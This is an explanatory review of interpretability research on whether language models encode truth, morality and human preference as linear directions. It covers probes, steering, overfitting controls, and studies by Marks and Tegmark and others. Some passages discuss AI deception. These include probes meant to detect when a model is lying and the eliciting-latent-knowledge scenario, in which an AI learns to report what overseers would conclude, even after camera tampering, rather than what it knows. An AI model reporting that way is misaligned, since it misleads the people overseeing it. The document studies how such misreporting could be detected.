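# Do language models linearly represent truth, morality and human preference? What the interpretability evidence shows

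## What is a linear direction, and what is it meant to show?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists in stages. Since about 2022, researchers who study these intermediate numbers have reported that a simple weighted sum of them can separate true statements from false ones. They have since reported similar results for separating morally right acts from wrong ones, and answers people prefer from those they don't. The weights in such a sum define a linear direction, so researchers usually say that a model "has a truth direction" or "represents truth linearly".

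The finding bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If a model already contains the concept its trainers have in mind, they only have to identify it for the model instead of teaching it, and labels with some mistakes might be good enough for that. This inference has more steps than it appears to, and they are easier to follow once linear directions have been explained.

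### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token starts as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes through a long series of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Both operations add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the vector at any layer is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state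 after the final layer.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of four models that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states, so a researcher has to decide which to read. Studies of truth usually use the hidden states at the final token, often the full stop, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final one has access to the whole sentence.

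The layer is harder to choose. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose it by experiment. They ran a model on a prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada, saved the hidden states, and swapped them one at a time into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". If a swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", the hidden state at that token and layer plausibly carried information about the statement's truth.

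A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector d in that space, and a hidden state h has a position along it given by the inner product d·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A model represents truth linearly if, for some d, d·h tends to be higher for true statements than for false ones. This rules out some arrangements that a curved boundary could separate perfectly, such as a tight cluster of true statements with a ring of false ones around it.

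The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, so we can't assume that truth, let alone morality, has a direction without testing for it.

### Two ways to find a direction

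The standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor that learns to predict a label from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. To build one for truth, a researcher collects statements with known labels (y = 1 for true, y = 0 for false), runs each through the model, records one hidden state per statement, and fits a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

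Fitting adjusts the vector w and the number b until the formula gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The vector w is the candidate truth direction, and b sets the boundary between "false" and "true". The probe has no access to the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

The second method needs no fitting. It subtracts the mean hidden state of the false statements, μ₀, from the mean hidden state of the true ones, μ₁. The result, d = μ₁ − μ₀, is the difference-of-means direction, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean direction.

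An invented model whose hidden states have only two numbers shows both the method and one complication. Suppose six statements produce these states:

| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Score along (3, −1) | Score along (7, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | (3, 1) | 8 | 16 |
| B | true | (4, 3) | 9 | 13 |
| C | true | (5, 2) | 13 | 25 |
| D | false | (0, 3) | −3 | −15 |
| E | false | (1, 2) | 1 | −3 |
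| F | false | (2, 4) | 2 | −6 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 3), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, −1). Statement A scores 3×3 − 1×1 = 8, and the other scores in that column are calculated the same way. A natural threshold is 5, the score of the point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 2.5). All six statements fall on the correct side of it. A new statement with hidden state (3, 3) scores 9 − 3 = 6, just above the threshold, so the classifier labels it true. With w = (3, −1) and b = −5, the logistic formula gives this statement σ(1), or about 0.73.

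Within each class, the two numbers tend to rise together (last column), and this shared variation has nothing to do with truth. A classifier can separate the classes better by discounting it, usually by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the two numbers vary together inside each class. Here that gives (7, −5), a direction about 17 degrees from the difference of means. The gap between the class means grows from 4.6 to 5.1 within-class standard deviations.

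Marks and Tegmark argue that the direction that best separates true from false statements can differ from the direction along which a model stores truth. Suppose the model stores an unrelated feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt away from the unrelated feature to reduce its interference, and so will miss the truth direction. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements does not tilt, provided the unrelated feature is equally common in both groups. If the feature is more common among true statements, the difference of means will also miss the truth direction, because it will include part of the unrelated feature.

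### Testing a direction

Researchers usually report a probe's success as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two true statements score 6 and 9 and two false ones score 2 and 7, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes well but scores the negatives higher.

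Such reversals show up in tests of transfer, which measure how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another without retraining. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC of about 0 on the second, so whatever the probes had detected changed sign when the sentence contained "not".

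AUROC and transfer measure what an observer can read from the hidden states. Steering and ablation change those states while the model runs. Steering adds a direction to see whether the output changes. In the example, adding (3, −1) to statement E moves it from (1, 2) to (4, 1), where it scores 11, among the true statements. The test is whether the model then treats E as true. Ablation removes a direction or component to see whether the model needs it. Removing (3, −1) from statement A leaves (0.6, 1.8), which scores 0, and every other statement would score 0 too. If the model relied on that direction, its performance should now drop. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this logic to grammatical information such as parts of speech. However, it is hard to remove only the target information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with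 Mean Projection or LEACE*, point out that a widely used removal technique also makes random changes to the rest of the representation, so a drop in performance may have little to do with the target.

The best vector for reading a concept can also differ from the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions, from the covariance-corrected direction to the plain difference of means, for both probing and steering. Stronger steering disturbs more than the target concept, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, covering truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence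 that the same vector controls behaviour.

### From a direction to "what the model already knows"

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, presents the argument that makes these measurements important. Developers align models largely by having people rate outputs and training on the ratings. This stops working well when people cannot judge the output, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. The ratings then become weak supervision, meaning labels from a supervisor less capable than the model, some of which are therefore wrong. A model trained on these labels might learn to reproduce the supervisor's judgments, including the errors.

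Burns and colleagues argued that strong pretrained models should already have good representations of the tasks that matter for alignment. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. They argued that the supervisor therefore doesn't need to teach the model a new ability, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". In their experiments, small models supplied the labels, and the large models trained on those labels usually outperformed their supervisors, though by margins that varied a great deal from task to task.

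Linear directions are evidence for this argument's premise, that the model already has the concept, and they suggest that the concept may be easy to reach. Burns and colleagues propose the success of a linear probe as one possible measure of a concept's salience, meaning how readily training settles on that concept rather than another that fits the same labels. If a probe performs nearly as well as possible, the search for the right behaviour involves only one vector with a few thousand entries, instead of billions of adjustable weights. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion post to the paper, gives the example of training a model on questions people can answer, in the hope that it will extend the concept "truth" to questions they cannot. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*,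 later proved in a formal setting that eliciting latent knowledge in this way is possible, but the proof does not establish whether any particular model has the concept its trainers want.

### Six questions the inference must pass

Even if a direction separates a set of labels, we must answer at least six questions before concluding that imperfect labels will teach the model the intended concept. A good answer to one does little to answer the others.

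A label is decodable if a linear probe can predict it on examples outside the probe's training set. Most published findings are about decodability. A probe's failure is also informative, but a linear probe can fail even when the information is present in another form, as in the ring-shaped arrangement described above. *Amnesic Probing* nonetheless treats a probe that does no better than chance as proof that the model cannot use the information.

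A probe can detect a property from the words in a sentence even if the model doesn't compute that property. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced hidden states with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers and involve no processing of the sentence. Averages of these vectors distinguished sentences describing pain from closely matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. A probe on a language model has to outperform this kind of baseline before its success is good evidence about what the model computes.

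Even when a probe finds a property that the model does compute, that property may be only a correlate of the target concept, meaning something that goes with it in the training data, such as how likely a sentence is or how pleasant its tone. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why this problem is especially likely with truth. Researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes, and on such statements "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by the scientific community". More data of the same sort cannot separate these properties. Models also appear to pack many features into overlapping directions, so a direction estimated from a limited sample can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns.

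Another question is whether the direction still works in new domains and on questions people cannot check. Transfer tests can settle whether it works in new domains. Its performance on uncheckable questions cannot be tested directly, because any question with a reliable label is one that somebody could check. Researchers can approximate such a test, for example by hiding known answers from a deliberately weak supervisor, but applying the result to truly uncheckable questions still takes what *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls a "leap of faith on generalization".

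A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output, so finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern inside a system represents something only if the system uses the information in performing its task. Herrmann and Levinstein also include use among their four requirements for a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across domains. Successful steering suggests that the model uses the direction, but pushing activations along it can change an output that the model normally produces by other means. Ablation, which removes the direction, tests more directly whether the model relies on it.

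The last question is whether weak supervision would select this concept over its rivals, which concerns training more than the model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera, and a second component of the AI learns to answer their questions about what is happening. One version of that component, the direct translator, reports what the AI's own model of the world implies. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. When the people who label the training data are right, both versions give identical answers, so training doesn't favor either. When the labelers are wrong, for example because someone has tampered with the camera, the simulator matches the labels better. So even if a model has a clean, general truth direction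 that it uses constantly, training could still select "what the supervisor would say". Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may understate this risk, because future models will probably represent human judgment far more saliently than their large models represented the quirks of small ones.

The answers to these questions can differ for truth, morality and human preference. Whether Paris is in France does not depend on what any labeller thinks, so researchers can build cases where truth and popular opinion differ and test which one the probe predicts. Moral labels are mostly human verdicts. Work such as *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) applies the same linear probes to them, but a probe that predicts these verdicts may have found either wrongness or what annotators call wrong, and researchers cannot tell which from the labels alone. Preference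 is even harder to separate from its labels. A dataset of human choices records what the raters picked, so a perfect model of the raters scores perfectly, even when they picked a longer or more flattering answer over the one they would have wanted on a closer look.

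## How much does a probe's accuracy prove?

The case for a truth, moral or preference direction usually starts with a probe's accuracy, but a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model represents. Some of these reasons are easy to rule out. Ruling out the others requires a comparison that many studies omit.

### More dimensions than examples

Suppose a researcher labels 64 statements as true or false and records a hidden state of 2,048 numbers for each. A linear probe then has 2,049 adjustable numbers, one weight per entry plus the offset b. Requiring it to output +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one gives 64 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns. Except for special arrangements of the hidden states, these equations have solutions whatever the labels are, so a probe can match all 64 labels even if they were assigned by coin flips.

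Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count. It applies to N points in general position in d dimensions, which means there are no coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. The number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When N is at most d + 1, the terms in the bracket add up to 2^(N−1), so L is 2^N and every labelling is separable. In a plane, a line can produce all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. The separable share falls to one half at N = 2(d + 1), which for 2,048 dimensions is 4,098 examples.

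Probing datasets are often small enough for a linear classifier to overfit. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier fitted the training labels perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer, including 26 of 28 layers for a dataset of statements about cities. Real signal may account for much of that fit, but training accuracy can't distinguish it from overfitting.

The remedy is to score the probe on examples it was not fitted to. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this carefully for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. The researchers trained on four fifths of the data and scored the remaining fifth, rotating until they had scored every example. They chose the probe's settings using only the training portion. They then shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to see how the probe scored on meaningless labels. Held-out scoring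 worked well in *To See or To Please* (2026), which studied models that read both images and text. Probes trained on random labels averaged 48% to 49% on held-out data, while probes for whether the model had received the real image peaked at 99% or more.

The held-out examples have to be separate from the training data, though. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrected a preference probe's accuracy from 84.5% to about 61% after finding that the test rows were derived from the probe's training pairs.

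A probe can score well on held-out statements even if its direction is wrong. In an idealised case, a researcher has 64 statements, half of them true. The actual means of the two classes are 6 standard deviations apart, and the hidden states scatter equally in all 2,048 dimensions. Each class mean is estimated from only 32 examples, so it is slightly off in every dimension. The resulting error in the difference between the means is a vector about 11 standard deviations long, nearly twice the length of the real difference. The estimated difference-of-means direction is therefore about 62 degrees from the true one, yet it classifies about 92% of new statements correctly. Another sample of 64 statements would typically give the same accuracy with a direction 77 degrees from the first. These angles are only illustrative, because real hidden states scatter more in some dimensions than others.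 But steering and ablation use the vector itself, so it is worth checking whether separate samples give similar directions before using one for either purpose.

Cover also showed that training labels can leave a new point ambiguous, meaning that some hyperplanes that fit the labels put it on one side and others put it on the other. With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Even with 6,144 examples, or three per dimension, about half of new points are ambiguous if the labelling is picked at random from those a hyperplane can separate. Cover sets aside two things that help in practice. Real classes cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between them. A probe trained on few examples relies on both to generalise, because the labels alone do not determine the boundary.

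### Learning the task instead of reading it

Scoring a probe on held-out examples can reveal whether it has memorised individual training examples, but not whether it has memorised something the training and test examples share, such as their words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for the second kind of memorisation, using probes trained on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

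Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it fixed. If "cat" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence, including those in the test set. ELMo cannot have learned these invented labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

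| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but more than 21 points higher on random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is more selective, but its 71.2% accuracy on random labels suggests that it can memorise too. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which would make it easier for the probe to memorise labels there.

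A statement in a truth dataset usually appears only once, so a researcher has to decide what else a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, tests probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they must be using information besides position.

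### Is the information already in the text?

A more radical objection is that it makes no sense to ask how much information hidden states contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) starts from mutual information, I(T; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about a label T. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can increase it. A model computes its hidden states H from the sentence S, so I(T; H) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

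Applied to truth, this means that the hidden states for "The city of Paris is in France" carry exactly as much information about the statement's truth as the sentence does. A powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn geography and judge the statement from the text alone. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the hidden states encoding it, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

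The usual reply, which Pimentel and colleagues discuss, is that hidden states may make some information easier to extract. Their own experiments support this. They compared hidden states from BERT, another early language model, with static word vectors for predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's hidden states are at least as informative as the static vectors, yet their estimated mutual information with parts of speech was lower in six languages. The researchers attribute this to limited training data. A finite probe measures what it can learn from its examples, which is different from mutual information.

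*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this quantity in bits. A sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. The bit count reflects both how accurate a probe can become and how much effort it takes to reach that accuracy, so two representations that allow the same final accuracy can receive different scores.

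Ease of extraction is the right thing to measure for the argument about weak supervision. Enough knowledge of the world would settle whether a statement is true from its text alone, so the argument depends on the model having already worked this out and represented the result in a form that a probe can learn to read from a few imperfect labels. It also matters whether the model or the probe memorised a fact. A probe can reveal something about the model if the model learned in pretraining that Paris is in France, but not if the probe learned the pairing from its own training examples.

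### What the wording gives away

High selectivity is weaker evidence that hidden states encode the target property than Barez and colleagues take it to be, because random labels also break the link between the target and anything correlated with it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's hidden states to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive questions. It was 100% accurate on held-out questions and easily beat 5,000 runs with shuffled labels. But each type of question came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout. After the researchers removed every linear trace of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

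The paper concludes that format explains the entire separation, but the test cannot establish that. Benchmark and question type coincide exactly in this dataset, so removing all linear traces of one also removes all linear traces of the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the type of reasoning. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy on such data cannot establish whether a probe is detecting format or type of reasoning.

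Comparing a probe with a classifier trained only on the text is more informative. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) made this comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A classifier using weighted word counts reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.97, and probes on hidden states beat it by only 0.01 to 0.03 for one model and 0.03 to 0.08 for the other. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both a text-only control and shuffled labels, because they detect different problems.

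Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds the comparison into the score. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, such as short sequences of letters and words. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

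The scores are accuracies for categories and R² (the share of the variation that a prediction explains) for quantities. A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a U of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Garg first tested the method on small models trained to pool the results of simulated studies, where both reference points are known. When the simulated data became noisier, the R² of a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so its R² fell because the data were noisier, not because the model's representation had deteriorated. Raw scores from different datasets are hard to compare because their ceilings can differ too.

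Garg then revisited four well-known studies that reported that language models represent the locations of places, the Othello board, the truth of statements, and the attributes of their users. For the text datasets, the floor is the score of a classifier trained only on the wording of the probe's training examples. The ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. This can only lower a positive U, but a better classifier would raise the floor, so the values of U are approximate.

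| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
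| Truth of negated translations, after training on cities and their negations | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A user's age group | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The spelling of a place name is a good clue to where in the world the place is, but a probe still predicts location much better than spelling alone. Within New York City the probe is barely better, because names often contain a borough or a street number. In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. The baseline for Othello uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores the flips. A linear probe for black and white is less accurate than that baseline. Relabelling the squares relative to the player whose turn it is raises the linear probe's accuracy to 0.99, so the model does track the flips, but relative to the current player, which the black-and-white labels had obscured.

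For user attributes, the wording of the conversations predicts the label about as well as the published probes do. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or social status, so the text contained clues by design. The probes' success therefore neither establishes nor rules out that the model forms a picture of its user. Because the wording leaves so little room for improvement, tiny differences in accuracy change U a lot, and the raw scores are a better guide.

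Marks and Tegmark's truth probes do well on the most important test, which is transfer between datasets. Within a single dataset, a classifier that uses only wording scores near chance on most of their statements, including 0.46 on the locations of cities. But it reaches 0.99 and 0.97 on the two datasets of number comparisons, so a high probe score within either of them shows little. Transfer is stronger evidence because wording clues in one set of sentences seldom help with another. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.96 on Llama-2-13B and 0.99 on Llama-2-70B. The probes were therefore not relying on a pattern of letters and words that they could have learned from their training sentences.

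Some transfer floors are well below chance because a clue reverses between datasets. In the "larger than" statements, a sentence that begins with a big number is usually true, and in the "smaller than" statements it is usually false. A wording classifier trained on the first set got every statement in the second wrong, scoring 0.00. The published probes scored 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one on the same transfer, so the smaller model's probe failed in much the same way as the wording classifier.

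A milder reversal occurs between the city statements and their negations. The negated set repeats each pairing of city and country, adds "not" and flips the label. A classifier that has memorised the pairings therefore tends to mislabel the negated statements, which puts the floor at 0.35. The probes scored 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger. Because a floor below chance would inflate the headroom, Garg doesn't calculate U in these cases and instead compares the probes directly with the floor and with chance.

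### What a perfect score leaves open

Beating the wording floor, the accuracy of a classifier trained only on letter and word sequences, rules out only the clues that this classifier can learn. Those sequences don't capture how plausible a statement is or how often people assert it, since judging either, like judging truth, depends on knowledge from pretraining. A probe that tracked plausibility or how often a statement is asserted, instead of truth, could beat the floor on most truth datasets and transfer well between them.

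*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only to a model that is complying with its instructions. In that setting, the true answer and the answer the instructions prescribe can each be perfectly predictable from the other, so a probe for either one passes every test on similar data. Researchers can tell which one the probe has found only by testing it on cases where that relationship doesn't hold.

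A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. Sahoo and colleagues' probe separated their question types perfectly. They then steered the model along the differences between the types' mean hidden states. On their measure of recovered accuracy, this scored 40.0%, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same strength. About five of the 20 random directions did at least as well. A test with 20 comparisons could have missed a modest effect, but it gives no sign that the model relied on the differences between question types.

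## Can true and false statements be separated linearly?

Four papers from 2023 and 2024 built the case that models represent truth linearly, and each responded to a weakness in earlier work. The first used a nonlinear classifier.

### A classifier that failed on "not"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) starts from the idea that a model that predicts text well should have some internal record of whether a sentence is true. After the false sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to other planets.

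To look for that record, they collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a true statement from a reference table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made it false by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran the statements through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to classify each statement as true or false from the final token's hidden state. Because this classifier was nonlinear, it could show that the hidden states contained information about truth, but not that this information lay along a direction.

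The classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama-2. Llama-2's accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% on hidden states from the older model BERT, so the wording alone probably didn't reveal the labels. OPT also scored 54% when asked directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. The OPT classifier scored lower on 245 sentences that OPT had written, between 56% and 64% depending on the layer.

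In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these classifiers on a larger model, Llama-30b, and again got good results, including 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on scientific facts and between 43% and 56% on statements about companies, where guessing gives about 50%.

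When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only slightly, to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not outside it.

That conclusion is better supported for the classifiers than for the model. An accuracy of 37% means the classifier's answers partly reversed, but the model's hidden states might still contain a truth signal that the training data did not isolate.

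### Simpler statements and linear probes

Marks and Tegmark took up the problem in October 2023 with simpler statements, more varied sentence forms and linear probes. Their main datasets were:

| Dataset | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) |
| Spanish translations | 354 | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) |
| Negated cities | 1,496 | "The city of Baghdad is not in China." (true) |
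| Negated translations | 354 | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." (true) |
| Number comparisons | 1,980 with "larger", 1,980 with "smaller" | "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two." (true) |
| Pairs of city statements | 1,500 with "and", 1,500 with "or" | "It is the case both that … and that …" |

They took some care to keep the wording of a statement from giving away whether it was true. They sampled countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" sentences, each half was true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole sentence was true half the time. For harder tests, they used three messier collections from other researchers, the largest with 31,960 statements.

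The researchers used the swapping experiment with Toronto and Chicago to choose which hidden states to examine. In both 13-billion-parameter models they studied, information about the whole statement gathered at the closing full stop, in layers 7 to 13 of Llama-13B and layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. They took hidden states from the last layer in each range. The pattern was less regular in Llama-2-70B, where it appeared for cities but not for translations.

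Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark plotted the hidden states using principal component analysis, which ignores the true and false labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. On the simple datasets, true and false statements formed separate groups along the first two components. After the first few components were removed, a linear probe could barely separate the two groups. The leading components reflect truth only when the statements are alike in nearly every other way. In some of the messier datasets, they reflected other things, such as sentence structure.

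In the plots, however, the direction from false to true statements differed between datasets. In Llama-13B, the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite. The model may have no truth direction, only features that correlate with truth, such as how closely a city and a country are associated. Or it may have a separate truth direction for each kind of sentence. Marks and Tegmark favoured a third explanation, that the model has one truth direction plus other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. If so, training a probe on statements together with their opposites should cancel out the other features.

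The transfer results fit that reading. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated translations. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones also helped, although number comparisons look nothing like the other test sentences. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B with all three fitting methods. Garg's wording classifier scored at chance on the same transfer. Logistic regression and the difference of means performed about equally well in the two larger models, but the difference of means did worse in Llama-2-7B.

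A probe might still be detecting likely text instead of true text. To check, Marks and Tegmark had Llama-13B generate 10,000 passages that make no factual claim, ending each with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. They trained probes to tell the two endings apart and tested them on the true and false statements. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where a statement's probability has a correlation of 0.95 with its truth. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable, such as the negated ones. The truth probes trained on both polarities worked in both settings, so they must have used more than the text's likelihood.

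### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark tested whether moving hidden states along these directions would change the model's output. The prompt contained two correctly labeled statements about what Spanish words mean (for instance, the claim that "fruta" means "goat" was labeled FALSE), followed by a new one for the model to label. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states where they had located the information in the swapping experiment if the new statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. They derived the directions from datasets that contained no translations.

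Let D be the probability the model gives to "TRUE" minus the probability it gives to "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements, the size of the effect is

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the shift did not change D. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones. If D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises it to 0.56 for false statements, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. For true statements, the calculation uses the drop in D instead of the rise.

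| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
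| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities and their negations moved Llama-2-13B's true-or-false output for false translations 85% of the way to its usual output for true ones. Across all the truth datasets, difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons, even though the two kinds of probe classified translations about equally well.

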